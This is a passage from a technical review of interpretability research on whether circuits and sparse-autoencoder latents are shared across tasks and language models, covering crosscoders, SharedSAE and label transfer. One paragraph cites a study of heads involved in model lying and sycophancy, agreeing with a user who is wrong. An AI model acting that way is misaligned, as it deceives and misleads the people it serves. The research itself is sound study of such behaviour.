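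The other seven heads each belonged to only one circuit. The indirect object task used three "inhibition heads", which reduce the mover heads' attention to the repeated name, and one "negative mover head", which lowers the score of the word it attends to. The Colored Objects task used three heads that pass on information about which object the question refers to.

Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects because it seemed to need a similar strategy to the indirect object task, selecting one item from several in the prompt. Two less similar tasks overlapped much less. A task about completing a plausible year shared 3 of its 18 components with the indirect object task, and a task about naming capital cities shared 4 of 16. Overlap between the two original tasks also fell in larger models. Of the ten most important heads for each task, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2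 XL. Several of the heads in GPT-2 XL still worked as mover heads in both tasks, so the function recurred even though the most important heads differed.

Heads can also take over functions from one another during training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked the circuits for four tasks over 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. In Pythia-160m, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, and other heads took over.

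For the indirect object task, the main steps of the computation stayed the same after the circuit had formed, and they were similar in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Larger models used larger circuits (correlations of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task), and their circuits overlapped more from one checkpoint to the next. These results suggest that a description of the steps carries over better than a list of heads, but Tigges and colleagues tested the steps for one simple task in one model family.

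### Overlap across more tasks

Later studies compared more tasks and found less overlap. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. Half the tasks concerned the form of language, such as grammatical agreement, and half its use, such as reasoning and recalling facts. Circuits from the two groups overlapped little, and so did circuits for different tasks about form. Cross-task faithfulness, which measures how well the circuit for one task performs another, was higher within each group than between them.

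Kisako and colleagues also used ten tasks and five models. Circuits for sums in digits and sums in words overlapped relatively strongly, while circuits for calculating an expression and spelling it out did not. The main experiments scored only the first token of the answer, which weakens the comparison. For "2 * 1 + 3", a model can produce "two", the first word of the spelled-out form, without processing the rest of the expression.

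Another result is harder to reconcile with reuse. To calculate "6 + 2 * 5", a person must recognise that the multiplication comes first. But when models had one circuit for calculating and another for naming the first operation, neither circuit fully solved the other task. Kisako and colleagues suggest that models may calculate from memory or with a collection of shortcuts instead of working through the expression in order.

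Cross-task faithfulness and overlap may differ because overlap gives every edge the same weight. If a few shared edges account for most of the performance on a task, faithfulness can be high even when overlap is low. The shared parts can also be the weaker ones. *K-MSHC* (2025) reports that in Gemma-9B, the heads for grammar and arithmetic overlap by about 20% when weaker heads are included, but very little among the strongest. Overlap also depends on whether components or edges are counted. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that tasks in Gemma-3-12B shared substantially more components than edges.

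Some overlap arises by chance. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares the heads involved in lying with those involved in sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user who is wrong. It takes the top $\sqrt{N}$ of a model's $N$ heads for each task, so chance would produce about one shared head. With 1,024 heads, for example, each list has 32, and the expected overlap is $32^2/1024 = 1$. A head must also write in a similar direction in both tasks to count as shared.

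Two tasks can also share components because their answers have the same format. The tasks in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) both require a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads might weigh evidence or only produce the answer. The same doubt applies to the mover heads in GPT-2 Medium, since both tasks there end by copying a word from the prompt.

### Heads, neurons and latents

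Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether circuits are specific to their tasks. They used addition, Boolean logic, the indirect object task, multiple-choice questions about colours, and two sets of science questions. They counted a unit as part of a task's circuit if it ranked in the top 10% of units by estimated effect for at least half of the task's examples.

They then ablated each circuit by setting its units to zero. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average it loses when another task's circuit is ablated. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B, the only model on which they also tested sparse autoencoder latents. The third column shows how much of an example's top 10% belonged to the task's circuit, and the last column gives the specificity gap as a share of the model's normal accuracy.

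| Unit | Number in the model | Recurring within a task | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and feedforward blocks | 234 | 91–100% | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 239,616 | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| Latents | 425,984 | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Whole components recurred in almost every example, but ablating another task's circuit hurt performance on a task as much as ablating its own. Across the five models, the circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56, compared with about 0.05 for two randomly chosen tenths of a model. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were feedforward blocks. Addition and science questions have no obvious algorithm in common, so this kind of overlap is weak evidence that tasks share an algorithm. This criticism applies less to Merullo and colleagues' 78% because it counts only attention heads and because the two dissimilar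 tasks scored much lower.

Circuits of latents were specific to their tasks but varied from example to example. About 41% of an example's top latents recurred for addition, 29% for the colour questions and 22% for the indirect object task, but only 2% to 5% for the other three. Some of this variation probably comes from the subject matter, since two science questions may have little content in common. Feature splitting, which divides one feature among several latents, could also reduce recurrence. But in the three tasks with the most recurrence, dictionaries four times as large gave about the same figures, apart from a slight drop for addition.

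Latents that are specific to one task can also affect others. For addition and the multiple-choice tasks, ablating a task's own latents removed 55% to 100% of its accuracy, while ablating another task's latents removed 26% to 31%.

### Sparse probing

A less demanding way to look for reuse is sparse probing, which fits a classifier to a few latents. Researchers take examples from two classes, such as toxic and harmless text, and average each latent's activation over each class. They keep the $k$ latents with the largest difference. For example, a latent that averages 0.8 on toxic text and 0.1 on harmless text (a difference of 0.7) ranks above one that averages 3.0 and 2.5 (a difference of 0.5). To test for reuse, researchers would repeat the selection for a second task and check whether the same latents rank highest.

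Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, studied classification with public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Their tasks included recognising harmful prompts and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training). They measured performance by F1, a score that reflects both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The 9B models averaged above 0.85, higher than the 2B model. Latents from middle layers usually did slightly better than those from early or late ones.

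Gallifant and colleagues' results are good evidence that the dictionaries contain information useful for several tasks, and that the larger model's dictionaries contain more of it, but they don't establish that the same latents serve several tasks. In the comparison of tasks and model sizes, the classifier could draw on the whole dictionary, which had between about 16,000 and 131,000 latents, so it could have used different latents for each task. They did select latents by mean difference as a baseline for detecting toxic text in five languages, but this changes the inputs, not the task.

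Even if the same latent ranked first for two tasks, the model might not use it in both. A probe measures whether a latent's activation separates two classes, not whether the model uses that latent to produce its answer.

### What activates a unit and what it does

A label that describes what activates a latent can be accurate in two tasks even if the latent affects the answer differently in each, because later layers may respond differently to the same decoder direction.

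The clearest example is the inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium, which help with the indirect object task. In Colored Objects they are still active, and one of them still lowers the scores of the words it attends to, but their attention spreads over all the colour words, including the right answer. Replacing their outputs with those from another input improved the model's preference for the right answer by about 1% to 3%, so the heads were slightly harmful. They also respond to somewhat different inputs in the two tasks, a repeated name in the indirect object task and colours that need not be repeated in Colored Objects.

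A head's effect can also change between models. Tigges and colleagues studied copy suppression heads, which lower the score of words that have already appeared. In the indirect object task, these heads lower the score of the right name in GPT-2 Small but the wrong name in Pythia, as the negative mover head in GPT-2 Medium does.

Li and Subramani found that the latents that recur across examples of a task may not be the ones that determine the answer. In Gemma-2-2B, 256 latents recurred in at least half of the indirect object examples, but ablating all of them left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each example's own top latents instead reduced the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring latents represent the sentence template, while those that select the name differ between examples. They tested only one task. To show the same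 mismatch between tasks, researchers would have to measure the activation and effect of the same latent in both.

### Units that researchers group by hand

Researchers formed the groups they call "mover heads" and "inhibition heads". With latents, they often go further and merge several with related labels into one larger unit by hand. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, object to treating such units as the model's own. They argue that features, circuits and graphs make a model legible by imposing abstractions, which often come from the person explaining it. On this view, finding the same unit in two tasks might show only that the researcher grouped the parts the same way both times. Merullo and colleagues themselves write that the field has no well-defined criterion for including a component in a circuit.

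Interventions can partly test whether components play the same part in two tasks, because grouping them together implies predictions that can fail. GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of Colored Objects questions correctly. Merullo and colleagues predicted that it would do better if its three inhibition heads and one negative mover head worked as they do in the indirect object task. When they forced these four heads to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%. The mover heads also attended less to the wrong colours, as the account of the indirect object circuit predicts.

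The experiment shows that the inhibition and mover heads interact in a similar way in both tasks. It doesn't show that the model could have found the wrong colours on its own, because the researchers supplied them.

A fair test also needs a comparison. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the three heads specific to Colored Objects from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what guessing among three colours would give. Doing the same to three random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%. Li and Subramani compared each circuit with a random set of the same size and mix of components. Compared with these random sets, the Boolean logic circuits had little effect, although many of their components recurred from example to example.

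More than one grouping can pass such a test. Li and Subramani used two methods of estimating effects, and the groups of neurons they selected for the same task had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.16. Yet ablating either group removed about half of the model's accuracy beyond the loss from ablating random neurons.

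## Training one dictionary on several models at once

Matching and stitching both start from a dictionary trained on one model. Researchers can instead train a single dictionary on several models together, so that latent 3, for example, is the same entry for all of them. This removes the matching step, but it makes agreement between the models harder to interpret, because the training rewards agreement.

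### The crosscoder

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that rebuilds the activations of several layers or models from one set of latents. If $x_m$ is model $m$'s activation for a piece of text, then

$$z = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m W_{\text{enc}}^m x_m + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_m = W_{\text{dec}}^m z + b_{\text{dec}}^m$$

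Each model has its own encoder and decoder matrices, so the models can differ in width. The models share only the latent activations, $z$. A latent therefore represents the same feature in two models if it is active on the same text in both, even if its direction differs between them.

The loss adds up the reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \|x_m - \hat{x}_m\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_m \|d_i^m\|$$

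Here $d_i^m$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$ in model $m$. These directions can have any length, and the lengths show which models use a latent. If $d_i^B$ shrinks to zero, latent $i$ contributes nothing to model B.

The form of the penalty affects how readily latents become shared. Suppose a latent has an activation of 2 and a direction of length 1 in each of two models. If the penalty is the activation times the sum of the two lengths, it comes to $2 \times (1 + 1) = 4$ (leaving out $\lambda$), the same as for two separate latents that each serve one model. If it instead uses the length of the two directions joined into one vector, $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} = 1.41$, the shared latent's penalty is only 2.83, and training favours sharing. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum, and suggest the joined vector where finding layer-specific or model-specific features is unimportant. Even the sum gives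 some advantage to sharing, since one latent takes up less of the dictionary than two.

In a preliminary experiment, they trained a crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size and looked for layers that tended to use the same latents. The early layers of all three models formed one group and the late layers another, but the middle layers of the smallest model were separate from those of the two larger ones. They suggest this is because new kinds of representation appear in the middle layers as models grow. The high SVCCA scores between the middle layers of the two Gemma-2 models need not contradict this, because those scores covered only latents that had passed a matching filter and so could not reveal latents that only one model had.

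### Aligning the text

A crosscoder needs every model's activation for the same piece of text. Researchers have mostly used crosscoders to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, which is simple because both use the same tokens. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) introduces an algorithm for models with different tokenizers, which goes through both token sequences in parallel. If the next token in each sequence spells the same text, the algorithm pairs their activations. Otherwise, it adds tokens to the side with the shorter text until both sides match.

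For example, a model that splits "1989" into two tokens gets a two-token window. The algorithm keeps only the activation of the last token in each window, which is meant to reflect the whole window. The algorithm aligned 99.2% of 1,000 samples of web and chat text for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

Ognev and colleagues extended the alignment algorithm to four models. In 93% of windows, every model had a single token, and only 9 of about 11,500 passages failed to align to the end. Seven failures involved Khmer, Hebrew or Lao script, and the other two involved 17-digit identifiers. The corpus was English, so failures could be much more common in other languages.

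### Universal autoencoders and SPARC

A crosscoder computes $z$ from all its models at once, so a researcher who wants to study one of them has to run the others too. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this by encoding from one model at a time. At each training step, they choose a model $i$ at random, compute the latents from its activation alone, and have every model's decoder rebuild its own activation from them:

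$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^i (x_i - b_{\text{pre}}^i)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_j \|x_j - D_j z\|$$

$D_j$ is model $j$'s decoder. The dictionary can then be applied to any one model without the others. However, each encoder must activate latents that help reconstruct every model's activations, and these may not be the best latents for its own model. Thasarathan and colleagues trained their dictionary on three vision models and report that the most widely shared concepts also tended to matter most for reconstruction.

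SPARC, which Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues published in 2026, instead selects latents jointly by adding up the encoder outputs of all the models and keeping the $k$ latents with the largest sums. Every model therefore has the same active latents for a given input. According to Ognev and colleagues, SPARC first scales every activation to length 1, which discards its magnitude, and does nothing to stop one model from dominating the sum. Because the selection depends on all the models, reconstruction gets worse when SPARC has to select latents from one model's output alone.

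### How SharedSAE works

SharedSAE, the method of Ognev and colleagues, combines joint selection with the ability to run one model alone. Each model has its own encoder and decoder around a common set of latents. For each aligned window, the encoder gives model $m$ a vector of latent activations $a_m$. The method scales each vector to length 1 and adds them up, and the $k$ latents with the largest sums become active in every model:

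$$I = \text{TopK}_k\Big(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\|a_m\|}\Big)$$

The scaling is necessary because typical activation lengths differ by a factor of about a thousand among the four models. Take two models, three latents and $k = 1$:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 600 | 800 |
| Plain sum | 4 | 603 | 800 |
| Sum after scaling | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

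A plain sum selects latent 3, which model A doesn't use. After scaling, the sum selects latent 2 because both models use it. In a trial without scaling, Gemma-3 accounted for 93% of the total, whereas each model accounted for 25% with scaling.

The scaling affects only which latents are active. The dictionary then reconstructs each model's activations from that model's own unscaled latent values, so it uses 3 for latent 2 in model A and 600 in model B.

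A second part of the loss, called cross-reconstruction, requires each model's latent activations to reconstruct the other models' activations as well. Four models give 12 ordered pairs. Because the models differ in scale, the method multiplies one model's encoder output by the ratio of the two models' output lengths. In the example, the lengths are 5 and 1,000, so the ratio is 200 and model A's 3 becomes 600, the same as model B's own value.

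The last component lets one model run alone. In the example, model A by itself would select latent 1 and model B would select latent 3, although together they select latent 2. If training used only the joint selection, neither encoder would learn to select well on its own. So in half the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the latents for all the models. Ognev and colleagues call this vote-source dropout. In a trial without it, Gemma-3's dictionary explained only about 16% of the variance when Gemma-3 selected alone. With it, the figure was 73%.

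### Reconstruction

Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE on the base models Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. They used about 3.9 million aligned positions from educational web text and read activations at about 85% of each model's depth. For comparison, they trained a dedicated dictionary for each model and adapted three earlier joint methods to the same models and text.

The table gives averages over the four models. The last column shows how well the models predict text when reconstructions replace their activations. A score of 100% means no loss of accuracy, and 0% means the reconstructions do no better than the average activation.

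| Method | Explained variance | Explained variance, Gemma-3 only | Prediction recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated dictionaries | 83.1% | 86.8% | 96.3% |
| SharedSAE, one model alone | 80.3% | 82.1% | 95.7% |
| Universal autoencoder | 76.0% | 78.7% | 92.5% |
| SPARC, one model alone | 61.3% | 25.1% | 77.0% |
| Crosscoder | 57.4% | 23.3% | 88.2% |

SharedSAE keeps 96.6% of the variance that the dedicated dictionaries explain. Much of its lead over SPARC and the crosscoder comes from Gemma-3, where those two methods do badly. On the other three models, SPARC averages 73% and the crosscoder 69%. SPARC's figures also depend on rescaling each reconstruction to the true activation's length. With a single fixed scale for each model, its average falls to 49%.

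The last column understates how much worse the shared dictionary performs than the dedicated ones. The KL divergence, which compares the full set of next-token probabilities before and after the replacement, was 0.330 for SharedSAE and 0.274 for the dedicated dictionaries. The difference was larger for Qwen3, with 0.309 for SharedSAE and 0.186 for the dedicated dictionary.

SharedSAE has 478 million trainable weights, equal to the total for four dedicated dictionaries of the same size. Any saving therefore has to come from reusing labels and analyses.

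### Agreement between the models

When each model selected its own 128 latents for the same piece of text, all four selections shared an average of 59. Random selections with the same frequencies would share about 3. The shared latents alone explained 72.5% of the variance, compared with 80.3% for all 128.

Ognev and colleagues also correlated each latent's activations between models. The median correlation was 0.90 with joint selection, but that figure is inflated because the method forces every model to activate the same latents. The median was 0.79 when latents were selected separately for each model.

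For separately trained dictionaries, the median match between a latent and its best counterpart in another model was only 0.45. Two dictionaries for Qwen3 that differed only in their seeds reached 0.77. This control, which earlier comparisons of Gemma-2 models lacked, suggests that differences between models account for much of the mismatch, but it covers only one pair of seeds for one model.

SPARC's median correlation was zero when each model selected its own latents. The zero comes from the many rarely active latents that the three models other than Gemma-3 used. Gemma-3 used only 7,719 latents, while OLMo-2 used 31,097. On the latents that Gemma-3 used, its correlations with the other models were 0.74 to 0.77.

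Rare latents also limit what the SharedSAE results cover. About 10,800 of its 32,768 latents were active on at least 0.1% of tokens in every model. Another 2,800 reached that level in one, two or three models, and 19,200 reached it in none. Some rare latents do agree exactly across models. One, for the word "free", was active on about 0.05% of tokens, and its 15 strongest positions were the same in all four models.

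### Whether labels and effects carry over

The main test of a shared vocabulary is whether one label works in every model. Ognev and colleagues tested this on 100 latents, chosen to include common and rare ones. They wrote one label for each latent from the passages with the strongest combined activation, then scored it separately in each model. Only 10.6% of the label-model pairs reached the 0.9 threshold for clarity. The dedicated dictionaries did no better, so sharing doesn't seem to make latents harder to label, but with so few pairs reaching the threshold, the shared dictionary is still a poor vocabulary.

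Labels that worked in one model usually worked fairly well in the others. About 17% of the latents had a label that passed the threshold in at least one model. Across all four models, including those where they passed, these labels averaged 0.85 for clarity, 0.57 for responsiveness (whether the latent is active when the concept is present) and 0.40 for purity (whether it is inactive otherwise).

A second labelling test, in which Ognev and colleagues wrote labels from each model's passages separately and then compared them, gave a stronger result. For 88 of 90 latents, all four labels described the same concept. However, most of the 90 came from latents that were widely used and already highly correlated between models, so the result probably doesn't apply to the whole dictionary. In another set of examples, one latent's label was "marijuana or drug-related terms" for Qwen3 and "food or drug-related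 terms" for OLMo-2. For another, three models gave "word-initial uppercase fragment" and Llama-3.2 gave "class or gourmet".

The latents' effects on the output matched across models much less closely than their meanings did. When the same label was scored in two models, the scores for clarity, responsiveness and purity were all correlated above 0.9 between the models. The correlation was only 0.37 for faithfulness, which measures whether changing the latent produces the behaviour that the label describes, and 0.48 for another measure of a latent's effect on the output.

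Ognev and colleagues directly compared a latent's effects across models by adding its decoder direction to each model's activations and listing the 30 tokens that became most likely. The median overlap between two models was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched latents. This probably understates the agreement, because the same concept may promote different words in different models. For example, a latent for geological layers promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma-3 and Chinese words for the same idea in Qwen3.

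They also steered the models with 12 labelled latents. At twice a latent's typical strong activation, the share of texts showing the intended concept rose by 30 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model, though the texts became less coherent. Random latents of the same strength had almost no effect. Latents for broad topics often worked in several models, but those for particular tokens, such as month names, never did.

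### Whether training creates the agreement

The main objection to these results is that SharedSAE's training can produce the agreement that the tests then measure. In the three-latent example, suppose model A selects latent 1 on its turn. Model B's activation there is zero, so its decoder receives no signal and the error is large. Training can reduce the error by changing model B's encoder so that latent 1 is active on the same text. Cross-reconstruction also pushes the activations to be proportional.

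Joint training can find a shared feature in model B if model B's activations contain the relevant information in a form the encoder can extract. A dictionary trained only on model B might have divided that information differently. Agreement after joint training is therefore good evidence that the models contain similar information, but weaker evidence that separately trained dictionaries would find the same features.

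In trials without the cross-reconstruction loss, the correlation between models fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and the overlap in strongest positions fell from 20 of 50 to 10. Each model's own reconstruction hardly changed. The loss therefore creates some of the agreement, but a fair amount remained without it, and some of that could come from the shared selection. These trials used less data and a different number of active latents from the main experiment, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the others.

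The cross-reconstruction score also depends partly on the model being reconstructed, which helps select the latents and supplies the length used for rescaling. By this score, one model's latent activations explained an average of 75% of the variance in another model. A stricter test used latents selected by one model alone and a fixed scale for each pair of models. The reconstructions still recovered 92% to 96% of the other model's prediction, compared with 95% to 97% for that model's own latents, but the KL divergence roughly doubled.

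The objection does not apply to some tests, because they measure things the loss does not reward. The loss has no term for labels, so agreement between labels written separately for each model is evidence that the models share features, though it depends on how the latents were selected. The same is true of overlap in the tokens the latents promote.

The loss also does not compare decoder directions between models. Among the latents that all four models used, the pattern of distances between directions had an RSA of 0.31 across models, compared with zero for shuffled pairs. SVCCA was 0.34, compared with 0.17. This evidence is cleaner than the correlations between activations, but weaker. Ognev and colleagues think the best answer is to attach new models to the finished dictionary, since those models could not have influenced which latents it contains.

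The models also agreed on Wikipedia text, which the dictionary had not been trained on, with a median correlation of 0.72 between models. On artificial data with 512 known concepts, the shared dictionary recovered as many of them as separate dictionaries that were matched afterwards. This shows that sharing a dictionary doesn't necessarily lose concepts the models have in common, but it doesn't show that the real models have the same concepts.

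The experiments also cover a narrow range of conditions. All four main models have 1 to 2 billion parameters, the text is all English, and the main results come from one depth. A trial at the middle layers gave different cross-reconstruction scores. Larger models might agree with each other either more or less than these do.

Three runs with different seeds explained the same amount of variance to within 0.3 percentage points for each model. But the seed experiments on single models showed that similar explained variance doesn't guarantee the same latents, so a dictionary that four models share could still be one of many possible vocabularies for them.

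### Reserving latents for one model

Joint training also makes it harder to find features that only one model has. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that crosscoders favour shared latents, because a latent that helps to rebuild both models reduces the loss more than one that helps only one. They measure exclusivity by the relative length of a latent's two decoder directions:

$$R_i^A = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}$$

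A value of 0.5 means both models use the latent equally, and 1 means only model A uses it. In an ordinary crosscoder for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the 500 latents most specific to Llama averaged only 0.89.

An alternative, the dedicated-feature crosscoder, divides the dictionary between the models before training. In the main version, 5% of its 131,072 latents are reserved for one model, 5% for the other, and 90% are shared. A reserved latent's decoder direction for the other model is fixed at zero. The crosscoder reconstructs each model's activations from only that model's reserved latents and the shared ones, so training doesn't push a reserved latent to become useful to the other model.

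On artificial data with 2,048 concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder. It also usually produced more false positives, either shared concepts it marked as exclusive or latents that matched no concept. This is the opposite of SharedSAE's problem. Training will put something in the 6,554 latents reserved for each model even if the models don't differ much.

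Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, train a gate between 0 and 1 for each latent, which splits its activation between a decoder common to all models and a private one for each. They object that in universal autoencoders and SPARC, the models share only the latents' index numbers, and each model has its own directions for them. Their method first projects all the models' activations to the same width, so that a shared latent can have one direction for all of them.

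On three vision models, the common decoder explained 54% of the variance, and adding the private decoders raised this to 60%. This split doesn't directly measure how much the models share, because the loss specifically trains the common decoder to reconstruct the activations on its own.

Jiralerspong and Bricken test whether a reserved latent is really exclusive to one model by using a stitch trained separately from the crosscoder. The stitch maps the latent's direction from its own model into the other, and they steer both models at a range of strengths. A language model rates the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. They leave out latents with no clear effect in their own model, since those would look exclusive for the wrong reason. The reserved latents scored 5 more often than the most one-sided latents of the ordinary crosscoder,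 many of which scored 1.

A bad stitch can also produce a high score. For example, a stitch failed to carry the smaller Gemma-2 model's steering vector for Greek to the larger model. That vector would have looked exclusive to the smaller model by this test, although the larger model had its own Greek steering vector. The formula also adds the stitch's constant offset to every direction it maps. A change in activation should be mapped by the matrix alone, so the offset could distort the effect in the second model.

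One latent with the maximum score made Llama write about floating islands, but when moved to Qwen, it produced repetitive sentences about "the user". Qwen probably does have some representation of floating islands. Jiralerspong and Bricken limit their claim to representations. An exclusive latent is a direction in one model with no linear counterpart in the other, and the other model may still have the concept.

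The method found some differences that affect behaviour. A latent reserved for Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, and one reserved for Llama controlled claims of American superiority. In a second pair of models, a latent in GPT-OSS-20B controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference that Jiralerspong and Bricken had not expected. But most of the reserved latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

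The results again depended on the random seed. In three runs with the 5% division, the broad latent for Party positions appeared every time, and the latent for American superiority appeared in two.

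## Carrying an existing set of labels to a new model

Joint training chooses the latents and fits the models to them at the same time. When a laboratory releases a new model, researchers would rather keep the latents and labels they already have and fit only the new model to them. The methods for doing this differ in which parts they train.

| Approach | Trained for each new model | Stays fixed | What can go wrong |
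|---|---|---|---|
| New encoder and decoder for an old dictionary | Encoder, decoder and biases | Latents and labels | The new encoder may use a latent differently from the old models |
| New decoder only | Decoder | Latents, labels and encoder | The latent activations come from the old models |
| Linear map | One matrix | Dictionary and labels | Every label gets a direction, even one with no counterpart |
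| Shared anchor examples | Nothing | The probe | The new model may arrange the same information differently |
| Concept labels in pretraining | The whole model | The list of concepts | Content outside the list has no name |

### A new encoder and decoder

Ognev and colleagues add a model to a finished SharedSAE dictionary by training an encoder and a decoder for it on text that the original models have also processed. The latents, their labels and the original models' encoders and decoders don't change. In half of the training steps, the new model selects the latents alone, as a single model does in half of the steps of SharedSAE's own training. In the other half, the original models select them jointly, so the new model learns to use the same latents as they do.

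In four tests, they trained a dictionary on three of their four models and added the fourth afterwards. They also added three models to the full dictionary: Qwen3.5-2B, Hunyuan-1.8B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Qwen3.5 is a hybrid in which three of every four blocks use linear attention, which takes less computation than standard attention. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct is the chat version of a model already in the dictionary.

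The table gives each model's explained variance as a share of what its dedicated dictionary explains. The last two columns show results for Ognev and colleagues' versions of two rival methods, applied to the same frozen dictionaries.

| New model | New encoder and decoder | New decoder only | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, held out | 97% | – | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B, held out | 98% | – | – |
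| OLMo-2-1B, held out | 98% | – | – |
| Gemma-3-1B, held out | 98% | 80% | 69% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, hybrid | 97% | 88% | 67% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, chat | 101% | – | – |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 101% | – | – |

The comparison is slightly generous because these dedicated dictionaries appear, from the figures, to have had less training than the ones in the earlier comparison of joint methods. Against those fully trained dictionaries, the four held-out models reach about 94% to 96%. Qwen3.5's dictionary explained 78% of the variance when Qwen3.5 ran by itself, but only 35% without the steps in which the new model selects alone.

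Adding a held-out model took less than 50 minutes on one GPU, while training the full dictionary took about four hours. Ognev and colleagues infer from the chat model's score that the old labels still hold, but a model can reconstruct its activations well from latents that it uses differently. The correlation between latent activations in the new and original models is better evidence. Its median was 0.785 for the held-out models, the same as between models trained together.

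Ognev and colleagues also examined six latents for individual concepts, which they had found by comparing matched pairs of texts. In the three models added to the full dictionary, these latents' activations correlated at 0.64 to 0.99 with those in each original model. But they had kept only latents that responded to their concept in all four original models, so these six were favourable cases. A stricter check would score a broad sample of the old labels on the new models' activations.

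These experiments partly address the earlier objection that joint training creates the agreement between models, since the latents were chosen without the added model. But the added model's encoder was trained on the original models' latent selections, so a dictionary trained on that model alone might have different latents.

### Fitting a single matrix

Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, avoid training an encoder or decoder. They start from a labelled Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma 2 2B and run the same 500,000 passages through Gemma and the new model. For each passage, they record the highest activation of every latent in the dictionary, which gives a table $A_c$, and of every unit in one layer of the new model, which gives a table $A_s$. A unit here is a neuron or one entry of the residual stream. They then find the matrix $T$ that solves

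$$\min_T \|A_s - A_c T^\top\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad TT^\top = I$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Each row of $T$ describes one unit of the new model as a combination of labelled latents. The constraint allows the fit to rotate or reflect the space but not to stretch it. To look for chess in the new model, a researcher takes the column for the chess latent, which scores every unit by how closely it matches. After rescaling, the same column can serve as a steering vector.

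Puri and colleagues tested whether this could find 454 neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B that already had reliable descriptions. They generated text fitting each description, ran it through Gemma, and translated the average latent activations into scores for Llama's neurons. The right neuron usually came first, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.97 (1 means the right answer always comes first). Ordinary linear regression, which has no constraint on stretching, scored 0.03.

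Single labels carried over less well. For each latent, Puri and colleagues compared the passages that activated it in Gemma with those that the translated direction ranked highest in the new model. The average precision was 0.36 to 0.49, versus 0.046 for a random ranking. An average precision of 0.49 means that if you stop at each correct passage in the ranking, about half of the passages up to that point are correct, on average. The search for neurons probably did better because it used a whole pattern of latents, which can identify a neuron even if each latent is translated imprecisely.

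Steering gave similarly mixed results. In GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 3B, the translated direction at its best strength achieved about 24% of the possible increase in texts about a concept. In the Llama model, it achieved 27% to 55% when Puri and colleagues steered single layers and 85% when they steered several at once. Random directions achieved 1% to 7%. The 67% and 69% for linear maps in the table above measure reconstruction, which Puri and colleagues did not attempt because their method is meant for search and steering.

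A translated label can also mislead, because the matrix gives a direction even for a latent with no counterpart in the new model. The method does not identify features of the new model that the old labels do not cover.

### The residual outside the old labels

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, make that missing part a separate object of study. They trained a joint dictionary of 65,536 latents on four reference models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and had a language model propose labels for the latents. This labelled dictionary is the atlas. To add a new model, they fit only a linear decoder $D_\star$. If $z_A$ is the vector of latent activations that the atlas computes from the reference models, the new model's activation $h_\star$ splits into two parts:

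$$h_\star = D_\star z_A + r_\star$$

The term $D_\star z_A$ is the part of the new model's activation that the existing labels describe, and $r_\star$ is the residual. Suppose a latent for desserts has activation 2 on some passage, and the new model's fitted direction for it is $(1,\ 0)$. If the new model's activation is $(2,\ 1.5)$, the atlas accounts for $(2,\ 0)$ and leaves a residual of $(0,\ 1.5)$. Wu and Che then train a second sparse autoencoder on the residuals alone, and its latents need new labels.

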